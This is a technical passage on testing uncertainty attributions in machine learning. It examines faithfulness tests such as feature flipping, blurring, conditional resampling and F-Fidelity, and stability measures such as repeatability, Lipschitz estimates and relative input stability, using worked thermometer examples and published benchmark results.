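An explanation of uncertainty is faithful if it reflects what the model's uncertainty estimate depends on. An attribution can be unfaithful even when its contributions add up to the right total, because it can assign them to the wrong features. People use uncertainty attributions to decide which data to collect, which cases to pass to a human reviewer and whether to trust a prediction. Schiller and colleagues warn that an unfaithful attribution can mislead people in all of these decisions.

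A faithful explanation doesn't help if the uncertainty estimate is wrong. Suppose every network in an ensemble has learned the same mistake about wet roads. Their predictions agree in the rain, so the ensemble variance is low, and a faithful explanation attributes none of it to rain. A driver would want a warning about the rain, but providing one would require a better ensemble.

Sarpong and Commey list several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. One checks whether the feature contributions sum to the output, so any method that satisfies conservation passes automatically. Others measure how far the output falls when the features with the largest contributions are removed, or how much of the output remains when only those features are kept. Most tests of uncertainty attributions use removal.

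### Feature flipping

The standard removal test for tabular data is feature flipping. It starts with one input, its uncertainty score and its attribution, and the tester then does the following:

1. Rank the features from the largest contribution to the smallest, with the most negative last.
2. Replace the value of the top feature with a substitute, such as zero or a value drawn from the training data.
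3. Recompute the uncertainty.
4. Continue down the ranking until no original value is left.
5. Plot the uncertainty against the number of replaced features and take the area under the curve.

If the explanation is faithful, the uncertainty should fall early, so a small area is good.

In the earlier example of two thermometers, the readings are 2 and 1, and the variance is the squared difference between them. Each reading is replaced with zero in turn. Replacing thermometer 1 first gives variances of 1, 1 and 0. Replacing thermometer 2 first gives 1, 4 and 0, because readings of 2 and 0 are further apart than 2 and 1. If we join the points with straight lines and divide the area under them by the number of steps, we get 0.75 and 2.25. Explanations that rank thermometer 1 first therefore score better on this test, and diag, marg, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and Gradient × Input all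 do so.

All five score 0.75, although their contributions range from 2 to 4 for thermometer 1 and from −2 to 1 for thermometer 2. An explanation of (100, 99) would also score 0.75, because the test checks the order of the contributions but not their sizes. Checking the sizes is difficult because replacing thermometer 1 alone doesn't lower the variance, even though marg gives it a contribution of 2.

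*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a related test for predictions, which adds random noise to the top-ranked features and averages the absolute change in the output. This works less well for uncertainty. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on either thermometer raises the variance from 1 to 2 on average, and the average absolute change is the same for both, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. Taking the absolute value also means that a feature that lowers the uncertainty counts as much as one that raises it, which doesn't help someone asking why the model is unsure.

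### A benchmark on seven datasets

Bley and colleagues ran feature flipping on seven regression datasets, including California house prices, bicycle hire in Seoul and French electricity prices. For each dataset they trained ten networks and used the variance of the ten predictions as the uncertainty score. They replaced each flipped feature with a random draw from an estimate of its distribution given the features still in place, a procedure known as conditional resampling. They averaged the area over the 100 test inputs with the highest variance. They then repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout.

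In the table, the prefix "Cov" marks the covariance method. CovLRP applies it to LRP, and CovGI applies it to Gradient × Input. Methods without the prefix explain the variance directly.

| Method | Average area, deep ensembles | Area on kin8nm, deep ensembles | Average area, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovLRP-diag | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP-marg | 0.284 | 0.372 | 0.382 |
| LRP | 0.288 | 0.409 | 0.398 |
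| CovGI-diag | 0.291 | 0.390 | 0.371 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.357 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.333 | 0.384 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.338 | 0.410 | 0.432 |
| CovGI-marg | 0.343 | 0.404 | 0.434 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.510 |

With deep ensembles, CovLRP-diag was best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets. The exception was kin8nm, a simulation of a robot arm with eight inputs, where sampled Shapley values did best and CovLRP-marg also slightly outperformed CovLRP-diag. Bley and colleagues say that CovLRP-diag "systematically" outperforms the other methods, which is a little too strong.

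It is also hard to say how much of the success comes from the covariance step. Starting from plain Gradient × Input, switching to LRP improves the average by 0.050 and adding the covariance step with diag improves it by 0.047, but doing both improves it by only 0.069. The published scores include neither error bars nor the score of a random order, so we can't tell whether the 0.019 difference between LRP and CovLRP-diag is large.

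A plain average also gives little weight to datasets on which every method has a small area. On the French electricity data, the area for sampled Shapley values was a third larger than for CovLRP-diag (0.055 against 0.041), but this difference accounts for only 0.002 of the gap between their averages.

Sensitivity analysis, which ranks features by the slope of the uncertainty, came last on every dataset. This shouldn't count too heavily against it, because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, while flipping usually makes a large one. Depeweg and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to find the features an operator should monitor to keep the model in regions where it is confident. In the thermometer example, the slopes are 2 and −2, so the two features tie if they are ranked only by the size of the slope.

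### Why diag beats marg

Diag had a better average than marg with both LRP and Gradient × Input, although it doesn't add up to the variance. Bley and colleagues say this is because interactions hold only close to the input. That fits how the test works, since the input moves further from the one being explained as the test replaces more features.

This happens, for example, when two linear models disagree about three features. In one model, the contributions of features 1, 2 and 3 differ from the average by 4, −3 and 1, and in the other by −4, 3 and −1. The variance is (4 − 3 + 1)² = 4, but the substitute is again zero.

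| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Order of replacement | Variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diag | 16 | 9 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 1, 0 |
| Marg | 8 | −6 | 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 9, 0 |

Marg correctly shows that feature 2 lowers the variance of the original input, because it offsets feature 1. Once feature 1 is removed, feature 2 has nothing to offset and becomes the main source of disagreement. Marg still ranks it last, and the variance rises to 9.

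Diag's advantage comes partly from how the test works. In linear models, when removed features are replaced with zero, the variance left with one feature remaining is exactly that feature's diag value, so the end of the curve favors diag by construction. The beginning of the curve is more useful to an engineer who can check only one or two sensors. Stopping the test after a few features would better match that situation and might well change which summary scores best.

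### Blurring tests for images

Setting pixels to zero leaves black patches in an image, so researchers often blur the pixels instead. In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez and colleagues ran two blurring tests on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces.

The removal test blurred the pixels that contributed most to the entropy and recorded the largest percentage reduction so far. Suppose an image's entropy starts at 1 nat and goes to 0.9, 1.3, 0.6 and 1.5 as the blurring spreads. The recorded reductions are 10%, 10%, 40% and 40%. The record omits the increases, so an explanation that makes the entropy rise and fall can score as well as one that lowers it steadily. Even a random order is credited with the largest reduction it reaches by chance.

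The inclusion test instead starts with a fully blurred image and reveals pixels, beginning with those that should lower the entropy most according to the explanation. The score is the area above the entropy curve, so higher is better.

The two tests can disagree badly. On digits, LIME scored 0.993 in the inclusion test and the full method of Perez and colleagues scored 0.999, but in the removal test LIME removed 2% of the entropy at the 5% mark and their method removed 87%. Every method scored above 0.95 in the inclusion test on digits, so the test can hardly distinguish good explanations from bad ones there. It separated the methods better on the photographs of smiles, where LIME scored 0.231 and their method scored 0.737.

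Wang and colleagues adapted the removal test for UA-Backprop and other methods, using deep ensembles on four image datasets. They blurred at most 2% or 5% of the pixels and reported the largest reduction in epistemic uncertainty. On average across both limits and all datasets, UA-Backprop reduced uncertainty by 61%, compared with 58% for Blur IG (a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image) and 39% for CLUE. But UA-Backprop did best in only one of the eight comparisons, CIFAR-100 at 2%. Blur IG did best in five, including CIFAR-10 at 5%, where it removed 97% of the uncertainty and UA-Backprop removed 85%. UA-Backprop's consistency across datasets is useful, but it ranks first only when the results are averaged.

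Wang and colleagues tested only the maps of epistemic uncertainty, because blurring an image is likely to increase its aleatoric uncertainty. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the other maps untested. They also observed that aleatoric uncertainty often makes up most of the total, so a map of the total often shows mainly the kind of uncertainty they didn't test.

The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable. In the test by Perez and colleagues, CLUE removed 29% of the entropy from handwritten digits at the 5% mark, while in the test by Wang and colleagues it removed 87% of the epistemic uncertainty at 5% of the pixels. The two studies explained different quantities, used separately trained classifiers and summarised the results differently, and any of these differences could account for the gap.

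### Measuring accuracy instead of uncertainty

Iversen and colleagues explain a predicted noise variance. To test their explanation, they perturbed the features it marked as relevant and checked instead whether the model's predictive performance got worse, according to Schiller and colleagues.

Whether this is a good test depends on the measure of performance. In the earlier example with X and Z, the outcome has a mean of X and a standard deviation of Z, so a faithful explanation of the noise credits only Z. Changing Z doesn't affect the squared error because the predicted mean stays the same, but changing X increases it. An explanation that wrongly credits X would therefore score better than the correct one if performance is measured by squared error.

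A measure that scores the whole predicted distribution avoids this problem. If Z is 0.1 and the tester replaces it with 0.9, the model predicts far too much noise, and its average log loss (the negative log of the density it assigned to the actual outcome) rises by 1.70 nats. But a change in the predicted mean can also change the log loss, so tracking the predicted variance is simpler and more direct.

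### Removing a feature can create uncertainty

All removal tests become unreliable when the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. For explanations of predictions, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a classifier may fail on a picture with black patches because it wasn't trained on such pictures, however good or bad the explanation is.

The problem is worse for uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs, so a strange substitute directly changes the quantity that the test measures. Schiller and colleagues warn that removing a feature with a high attribution may add a source of uncertainty instead of taking one away. The tester would then see the uncertainty rise and wrongly blame the explanation for an effect of the substitute.

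The thermometers show how much depends on the substitute:

| Substitute | Thermometer 1 first | Thermometer 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 0 |
| 3 for both | 1, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A value that fits the other reading | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Setting both readings to 0 or both to 3 makes them match and leaves no uncertainty, but switching from one reference to the other reverses which order scores better on the test. Uncertainty jumps to 4 whenever the first replacement moves the readings further apart, which depends as much on the substitute value as on which thermometer is replaced. Shapley values with the same reference change in the same way, from (2, −1) to (−1, 2). A test can therefore give better scores to explanations that happen to use its own reference point.

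### Substitutes that fit the rest of the input

Conditional resampling, the approach in the last row, keeps the altered inputs plausible. Bley and colleagues and Schiller and colleagues both use it for tabular data. In the thermometer example, replacing either reading with one that matches the other removes all the uncertainty, so both orders get the same score. This is fair in a sense, since the uncertainty comes from the mismatch and either reading could be the wrong one. But the test can no longer rule out an explanation that attributes the uncertainty only to thermometer 2.

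Resampling can also undo the removal. Suppose a dataset stores a feature in two identical columns and the models use only the first. An explanation that credits the first column is correct. But when the tester replaces that column, the resampler restores its value from the second. The variance doesn't change until both columns are removed, so the correct explanation may score no better than one that credits the unused column.

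The resampler is also least reliable for unusual inputs. Bley and colleagues use a kernel density estimate for resampling, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the input in its remaining features. If the nearest example is 8 kernel widths away and the next is 10, the nearest gets about 66 million times the weight of the next, and the substitutes are practically copies of it. The benchmark uses the 100 most uncertain inputs, which are more likely than most to be far from the training data.

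Blurring is the usual choice for images because it keeps the rough layout of the picture. However, Perez and colleagues found that a very wide blur pushed images far outside the training data and made every method look worse. For each task, they chose the narrowest blur that made the model as uncertain as possible about fully blurred images. This gives the test a consistent endpoint, but they tuned the test on the same quantity it measures. Because blurring may push some images outside the training data, Wang and colleagues report medians, which limit the influence of those images without fixing them. A digit may also be ambiguous because a stroke is missing. An explanation that points to the gap is then right, but blurring the gap won't add the stroke or make the digit clearer.

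### Adapting the model to missing features

Another approach is to retrain the model so that incomplete inputs resemble its training data. ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes from the training data the features that an explanation ranks as important, then trains a new model. Zheng and colleagues object that each explanation method needs its own retrained model and that the pattern of deleted pixels can itself reveal the class. For example, if the pixels deleted from pictures of cats always form the shape of a cat, the new model can learn to recognise that shape.

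F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts missing, then uses that model to test all the explanations. The test removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, but never a larger share of the input than was removed during fine-tuning. For example, if the model was fine-tuned on images with up to 10% of their pixels missing and an explanation marks 40% of the pixels as important, the test still removes at most 10% at a time.

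To check whether this works, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to reasonable explanations, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They then compared this ranking with the one each test produced. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means a complete reversal. The results are for an image classifier on CIFAR-100, with the most important pixels removed first.

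| Explanation before the noise | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |

For GradCAM, plain removal and ROAR mostly rated the noisier explanations as better. F-Fidelity correctly tended to rate them as worse, but did not get the whole ranking right. This is strong evidence that a removal test can fail even when it measures ordinary accuracy rather than uncertainty.

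All these experiments measured accuracy. If F-Fidelity is applied to uncertainty, the fine-tuning can remove the disagreement between models that the explanation is about. In the thermometer example, the true outcome is four times the shared reading. Suppose we fine-tune both models on an equal mix of complete inputs, inputs with thermometer 1 set to zero and inputs with thermometer 2 set to zero. The best-fitting weights are 8/3 for each thermometer, so the two models become identical and the variance is zero for every input. The fine-tuned ensemble therefore can't be used to test an explanation of the original ensemble's uncertainty about readings of 2 and 1.

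Large networks wouldn't converge so completely, but fine-tuning would probably still make them converge somewhat. Anyone using F-Fidelity for uncertainty should at least check that the fine-tuned ensemble is uncertain about the same inputs as the original. Conditional resampling doesn't change the original ensemble, so it is the better choice for tabular data despite its faults.

### Small differences between good and bad methods

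Schiller and colleagues used feature flipping to compare several attribution methods within the covariance framework, always with the diag summary. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and with Monte Carlo dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of random units. They included LIME and sampled Shapley values because neither method meets the conditions under which the covariance explanation is valid, so a working test should give them clearly worse scores.

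| Data and estimator | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, dropout | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Wine quality, dropconnect | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| Digits, dropout | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.745 | not tested |
| Digits, dropconnect | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.504 | 0.490 | not tested |

On the wine data, LIME and sampled Shapley values came last, but their areas were only 6% to 9% larger than the best one. On the digits, Schiller and colleagues used GradientSHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values that also relies on random sampling, and it had the best score with both estimators. If the theoretical objection to these methods matters in practice, it has little effect on feature-flipping scores.

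The wine scores with dropout are also odd because even the best method has an area above 1. Schiller and colleagues discuss their scores as relative changes, which suggests that each curve starts at 1. If so, replacing the features made the model more uncertain on average. They attribute this to the low ensemble variance in their data. If the uncertainty starts close to zero, even a small increase is large in relative terms.

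The choice of test inputs probably contributes. Bley and colleagues also tested wine quality with dropout and conditional resampling, and CovLRP-diag got an area of 0.489, less than half the 1.115 that Schiller and colleagues found for the same kind of explanation. Bley and colleagues used much larger networks, but they also tested only the 100 most uncertain inputs, while Schiller and colleagues chose inputs at random. Suppose two inputs have variances of 0.5 and 1.5, and replacing all their features brings both to 1. The average variance stays the same, but the variances relative to their starting values are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

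Testing only the most uncertain inputs creates the opposite problem of making a poor explanation look better than it should. These inputs have unusually high variance, so nearly any replacement tends to lower it. Reporting the score of a random order would help in both cases, because it shows how much the uncertainty changes without any explanation.

### Comparing scores across uncertainty estimators

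Dropconnect had lower areas than dropout for every method on both datasets, and Schiller and colleagues conclude that dropconnect improves correctness. The caption of their chart for the digits gives dropconnect the higher scores, but their table and text both give it the lower ones. The scores alone don't support the conclusion, because the two estimators produce different uncertainties to explain.

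In their experiment, dropout acted on all the fully connected layers and dropconnect only on the last. The last layer of the wine network multiplies each hidden unit's output by a weight and adds the products. If dropconnect switches off each weight with probability p, the variance of the prediction is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared products. If the products are 2 and 1 and p is 0.3, the variance is 0.21 × 5 = 1.05. This variance falls whenever the last hidden units respond less strongly. Dropout also adds randomness in earlier layers, so its variance depends on the input in a more complicated way. The two flipping curves would therefore differ even if both explanations were perfect.

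In the thermometer example, the original pair of models has a best possible area of 0.75. A second pair, with weights of (3, 2) and (1, 2), disagrees only about thermometer 1. For readings of 2 and 1, the variance of this pair is 4. Replacing thermometer 1 with zero removes all of it, so the curve, as a fraction of the starting variance, is 1, 0, 0 and the area is 0.25. Both explanations rank the features perfectly, but the area for the first pair is three times the area for the second.

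Real differences between estimators can be just as large. In the benchmark by Bley and colleagues, the worst method with a deep ensemble on the Seoul bicycle data was sensitivity analysis, with an area of 0.368, while the best method with dropout was CovGI-diag, with 0.584. The lower area doesn't show that sensitivity analysis explains an ensemble better than CovGI-diag explains a dropout network. The same pattern appeared on kin8nm.

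A fairer score would measure how far an explanation gets from a random order towards the best possible one:

(area of a random order − area of the explanation) / (area of a random order − smallest possible area)

Random orders have an average area of 1.5 for the original thermometer models and 0.5 for the new pair. Both explanations now score 1, as they should. Finding the smallest possible area takes much more computation when there are more features, since the 11 features in the wine data allow about 40 million orders. Replacing the feature that lowers the uncertainty most at each step would approximate this area, but it can miss the best order.

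Without such a correction, comparing the rankings of explanation methods is safer than comparing their scores. CovLRP-diag had the best average in the benchmark with both deep ensembles and dropout, but sampled Shapley values fell from fifth of nine methods to eighth.

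## Stability across repeated runs and similar inputs

Suppose an engineer runs an explanation method twice on the uncertainty of one turbine forecast. The first run ranks air temperature as the top feature and the second ranks fuel flow first, although neither the input nor the model has changed. The engineer can't act on either ranking. The explanation would be just as hard to use if the two runs agreed but the top feature changed whenever the temperature reading moved by a tenth of a degree.

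An explanation method can lack repeatability, meaning that its explanations differ between runs with different random seeds. It can also lack continuity, meaning that its explanations change abruptly between similar inputs. A deterministic method is perfectly repeatable but can still lack continuity, while a method that samples at random can vary between runs even if its average explanation changes smoothly across inputs.

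### Disagreement between models is not instability

People who use ordinary feature attributions often want them to stay the same across equally good models. This criterion can't apply unchanged to the covariance method of Bley and colleagues, because that method uses the variance of the attributions across the ensemble as the uncertainty attribution.

In the thermometer example, model A's contributions are (6, 1) and model B's are (2, 3). A test that penalised this difference would give its best score to two models with identical contributions. Their predictions would also be identical, so there would be no uncertainty to explain.

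The summary over all the models, such as the diag scores of (4, 1), should stay the same. Suppose training is equally likely to produce the weights of model A or those of model B. A very large ensemble will then have diag scores close to (4, 1). But an ensemble of two has a 50% chance of containing the same weights twice, in which case its diag scores are (0, 0).

### How many models the summary needs

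Each diag score is a variance estimated from K models or K random passes. If the contributions are independent and roughly normal, the relative standard error of that estimate is

√(2/(K − 1))

| K | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 14% |

Bley and colleagues used 10 networks or 10 dropout passes in their benchmark, and five networks for a study of face photographs. With 10 networks or passes (K = 10), the estimate of a contribution whose true value is 4 will typically fall between about 2 and 6. Occasional extreme values increase the error, which reaches 72% of the true value if the contributions follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

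Using too few models also makes the ranking of features unreliable. If one feature's true variance is twice another's and their contributions vary independently, estimates from 10 models rank them in the wrong order about 16% of the time. With 100 models, this happens less than once in a thousand runs. Extra dropout passes take little compute, so there is little reason to stop at 10, but training 100 separate networks may be impractical.

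Reusing a saved ensemble can hide this error. Ten stored networks and a deterministic attribution method give the same list every time, so a test that changes only the explanation's seed will show perfect repeatability, even though training ten new networks could produce a different list. That difference probably matters to someone deciding which data to collect, though not to someone who only wants to know about this particular ensemble. Recomputing the summary with one network left out at a time gives a rough estimate of the error without any new training.

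The ensemble variance also changes when the models change. If one set of dropout passes gives a variance of 1 and a second gives 2, a faithful explanation has to change too. It therefore makes sense to report how much both the uncertainty score and its explanation varied between runs.

### Measuring repeatability

Schiller and colleagues compute the attribution u of one input, repeat the computation M times with different seeds, and average the similarity:

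repeatability = (1/M) Σₘ sim(u, uₘ)

They use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists as vectors, and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the features. Both have a maximum of 1, and neither depends on the overall size of the contributions. If one run gives (2, −1) and the next gives (4, −2), both measures equal 1, although the total has doubled.

Unrelated explanations can also have a high cosine similarity when no contribution is negative, as with diag. Two lists of 11 random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so a score of 0.75 on wine data with 11 features would be no better than chance.

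The table shows the results for the wine data with dropout. It includes relative input stability (RIS), which measures continuity (lower is better), and the entropy of the contributions, which measures how evenly they are spread.

| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | RIS | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.976 | 0.961 | 24.1 | 1.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.979 | 0.967 | 25.9 | 1.704 |
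| Gradient × Input | 0.979 | 0.966 | 26.2 | 1.695 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.964 | 0.005 | 4.5 | 2.378 |
| LIME | 0.947 | 0.128 | 510.4 | 2.356 |

The sampled Shapley values have nearly the same cosine similarity as the best methods, but their rank correlation of 0.005 means that the order in one run is almost unrelated to the order in the next. Their entropy may explain the difference. It is very close to ln 11 = 2.398, the maximum for 11 features, which requires all 11 contributions to be equal. Two lists of nearly equal contributions have a high cosine similarity even if their entries are ranked differently.

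A simple calculation supports this. Suppose all 11 features have the same true contribution and each run adds independent noise of 20% to each. The cosine similarity would be about 0.96, the entropy about 2.38 and the rank correlation zero, almost exactly as in the table. This explanation is an inference from Schiller and colleagues' average scores, not one they offer, and only the individual lists could confirm it.

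Dropout itself might be why the feature contributions are so even. Shapley sampling runs the network many times for each explanation. If every run switches off a different random set of units, the measured effect of each feature includes noise from that change. The noise is about the same for all features and could easily hide the real differences between them. LIME also needs many runs per explanation, and its contributions are nearly as even. Keeping the same units switched off throughout each explanation would show whether this noise is the cause.

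Random sampling can produce stable rankings. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several methods for explaining predictions 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. On two of the datasets, the Shapley values hardly changed between runs because the sample size was large.

Their measure also shows which part of a ranking is reliable. For each feature, they estimate the distribution of its contribution across runs, then calculate how much two features' distributions overlap. The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if every pair among its top k features is at least a chosen distance apart. For two normal distributions with averages of 10 and 9, the distance is 0.55 if both have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.98 if both have a standard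 deviation of 0.25.

This would be more useful to an engineer than an average rank correlation. If the top two causes of uncertainty are always the same and the other nine change order, the correlation may be mediocre, but k is 2 and the engineer knows which two sensors to check. When the causes have nearly equal scores, k would be low even with moderate noise.

Rank correlation has the opposite problem on images. On handwritten digits, every method Schiller and colleagues tested scored 1.000. They suggest that either the metric isn't sensitive enough for so many features or the attributions really are that stable. Blank pixels could explain much of this result. Suppose 80% of the pixels are blank and always contribute zero, while the rest contribute positive amounts in a completely random order each run. The rank correlation would still be 0.98. Leaving out the pixels that are zero in every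 run would make the test much stricter.

### Measuring continuity

The usual measure of continuity is the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖u(x) − u(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The maximum is over inputs x′ close to x. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines "close" as within a fixed distance ε of x. A low value means that no small change in the input has a large effect on the explanation.

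Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, applied this measure to attributions of a predicted noise variance. For each dataset, they chose 200 test inputs at random and changed each one 100 times, drawing each feature's new value from an interval around the old one whose width was 2% of the feature's range in the training data. One dataset, on the academic performance of law students, had categorical features, which can't change by 2%, so they compared its inputs with real neighbours from the test set and used only inputs with more than five.

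When applied to the predicted variance, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were generally more stable than LRP. They were also generally more stable than CLUE and Watson and colleagues' method, which fits a second model to the errors. The ranking differed between datasets, which seems to support Iversen and colleagues' conclusion that the most stable method depends on the data.

The comparison also depends on the units, since the formula doesn't correct for the size of the contributions. Attributions of a variance are in squared units of the outcome, CLUE's are differences in the input features, and those from the error model are on a logarithmic scale. Even on the same scale, a method that gives larger contributions is rated less stable. If thermometer 1 moves from 2 to 2.1 while thermometer 2 stays at 1, Integrated Gradients changes from (2, −1) to (2.31, −1.1), a ratio of 3.3. Gradient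 × Input again doubles these contributions, so its ratio is 6.5.

Iversen and colleagues also used different models, with decision trees for the error model and neural networks for the other methods. A decision tree's output jumps whenever a feature crosses a threshold, so an accurate explanation has to jump too. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, showed that a model whose output is locally smooth lends itself to stable explanations. A poor Lipschitz score can therefore come from the model rather than the explanation method.

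Explanations of uncertainty need the uncertainty score to be smooth, and a smooth prediction doesn't guarantee this. For example, if one model predicts g(x) and another predicts −g(x), their average is zero everywhere, but their variance is g(x)², which can be jagged if g is.

### Relative changes

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) replaces absolute changes with percentage changes, so that methods with very different ranges can be compared. Schiller and colleagues adapt its measure, relative input stability, to uncertainty:

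RIS(x) = max ‖(u(x′) − u(x)) / u(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every contribution no longer changes the score, so Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input now tie in the thermometer example.

But dividing by each contribution gives very small ones a large influence. A contribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 has a relative change of 10, while one that rises from 0.4 to 0.5 has a relative change of 0.25. Most users would care more about the second. A list with a few large contributions and many tiny ones therefore tends to score worse than a flat list, which has no tiny entries.

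This probably helped the sampled Shapley values, which had the best RIS on the wine data even though their rankings were essentially random. Schiller and colleagues say the metric failed to detect the method's known flaw. But flatness can't be the whole explanation, because LIME's contributions were nearly as flat and its RIS was by far the worst. A few extreme inputs dominate these averages, so we may learn little about a typical wine from the gap between 4.5 and 510.4.

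For methods that use random sampling, RIS also mixes continuity with repeatability. In the earlier example of the flat list with 20% noise, two independent runs differ by about 28% per feature, which makes the numerator about 0.94 for 11 features even if the input hasn't changed. The ratio is then 4.7 for a relative input change of 0.2, and 94 for a change of 0.01. Using the same random seed for both inputs would remove much of this noise and give a better measure of continuity.

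### Inputs with similar uncertainty

The original version of RIS compares only inputs for which the model predicts the same class, because an explanation should change when the prediction does. Uncertainty scores have no classes, so Schiller and colleagues make 50 altered versions of each input and keep those whose scores differ from that input's score by less than 0.05.

Whether two variances count as similar under a fixed threshold of 0.05 depends on their units. Suppose a temperature forecast has a variance of 1.00 for one input and 1.04 for another, in squared degrees Celsius. The difference of 0.04 is within the threshold, but in Fahrenheit the variances are 3.24 and 3.37, and the difference of 0.13 exceeds it. The threshold is also too loose when the uncertainty is low, because variances of 0.01 and 0.05 count as similar although one is five times the other. For classifiers, the variance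 of a class probability cannot exceed 0.25, so 0.05 is a fifth of the entire range. A limit of, say, 10% of the input's own variance, with a small minimum for inputs that have almost none, would avoid most of these problems.

Inputs with the same uncertainty can need different explanations. The table compares thermometer readings of (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the variance is 0.01 for both.

| Explanation | Readings (1.1, 1) | Readings (1, 1.1) | RIS for this pair |
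|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from zero | (0.11, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.11) | 21 |
| Diag | (1.21, 1) | (1, 1.21) | 2 |

Integrated Gradients credits whichever thermometer reads higher, so its explanation changes when the readings swap, as it should. Its contributions add up to 0.01, which is the variance being explained. Diag looks ten times as stable, but its contributions add up to 2.21, or 221 times that variance. Choosing the explanation with the lower RIS would be a mistake here, at least for a user who wants to know why the variance is 0.01.

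### When an explanation should change sharply

Uncertainty often rises quickly at the edge of the training data, and the explanation should then change quickly too. Suppose the training data for the turbine model stop at an air temperature of 15 °C. Humidity contributes 0.5 to the variance everywhere. Temperature contributes nothing up to 15 °C, and above that it contributes 100 times the square of the excess in degrees. A correct explanation therefore attributes 0 to temperature at 15.0 °C and 1 at 15.1 °C, while humidity's contribution stays at 0.5.

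The Lipschitz estimate for this pair is 10, a poor score for a correct explanation. An explanation that gave temperature 0.5 at both points would score a perfect 0, but the engineer would see a temperature warning when there is no problem and too weak a warning when there is one.

RIS leaves the pair out because the variance jumps from 0.5 to 1.5. This avoids penalizing the explanation unfairly, but it also means that RIS doesn't test the explanation at the edge of the data, where users may need it most.

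*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* also proposes relative output stability, which divides by the change in the model's output instead of the change in the input. An adapted version could divide by the change in the variance. In the turbine example, the explanation and the variance both change by 1 in absolute terms, so the ratio would be a reasonable 1. But when the thermometer readings swap, the variance doesn't change, so the ratio is infinite.

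Comparing the explanation with the individual models' predictions would handle both cases better. When the readings swap, model A's prediction falls from 4.3 to 4.1 and model B's rises from 4.1 to 4.3, so both models have responded to the new input even though their predictions are still 0.2 apart. No one seems to have tested such a measure on uncertainty attributions, and it would need a correction for changes that shift all the predictions equally.

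### Stability without faithfulness

Explanations tend to be least stable for the inputs on which a model is most uncertain. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divided test inputs into three groups by epistemic uncertainty, added small amounts of noise and measured how stable the ranking of Shapley values was. On all three datasets, the rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, slightly less stable in the middle group and much less stable in the high-uncertainty group.

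In a second experiment, they left out the more uncertain half of the inputs. The average agreement between rankings (1 is perfect) rose from 0.82 to 0.94 for a dataset of dry beans and from 0.74 to 0.78 for wine. With LIME and a neural network on the wine data, it fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. These results are for explanations of predictions, not of uncertainty, but the covariance method builds on such explanations. People mostly ask for uncertainty attributions when the uncertainty is high, so an average stability score over randomly chosen inputs may overstate how stable the attributions are in those cases. A separate score for the most uncertain inputs would be more informative.

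Mikriukov and colleagues also report that explanations of low-uncertainty inputs are more faithful, because removing their top-ranked features changed the model's output more. This evidence is weaker because confident predictions start further from the decision boundary, so removing almost any important feature can change them a lot. A comparison with randomly chosen features would have helped to separate this effect from faithfulness. Still, it is plausible that stability and faithfulness often decline together, which would make an unstable explanation a useful warning sign.

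Stability doesn't show that an explanation is correct. Conti and colleagues prove that an explanation method's rankings become maximally stable by their measure if its results converge on the true contributions as its noise disappears, and those contributions all differ. But a method that doesn't use the model at all and returns the list (11, 10, 9, …, 1) for every wine is also maximally stable. It has perfect repeatability by both cosine and rank correlation, and its Lipschitz estimate and RIS are both zero.

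## Finding a source of uncertainty that is known in advance

A planted-source test can expose such a fixed list. The tester creates a known source of uncertainty, for example by setting one feature to a value far outside the training data, and checks whether the explanation points to that feature. A list that always puts feature 1 first will be wrong whenever the tester picks another feature.

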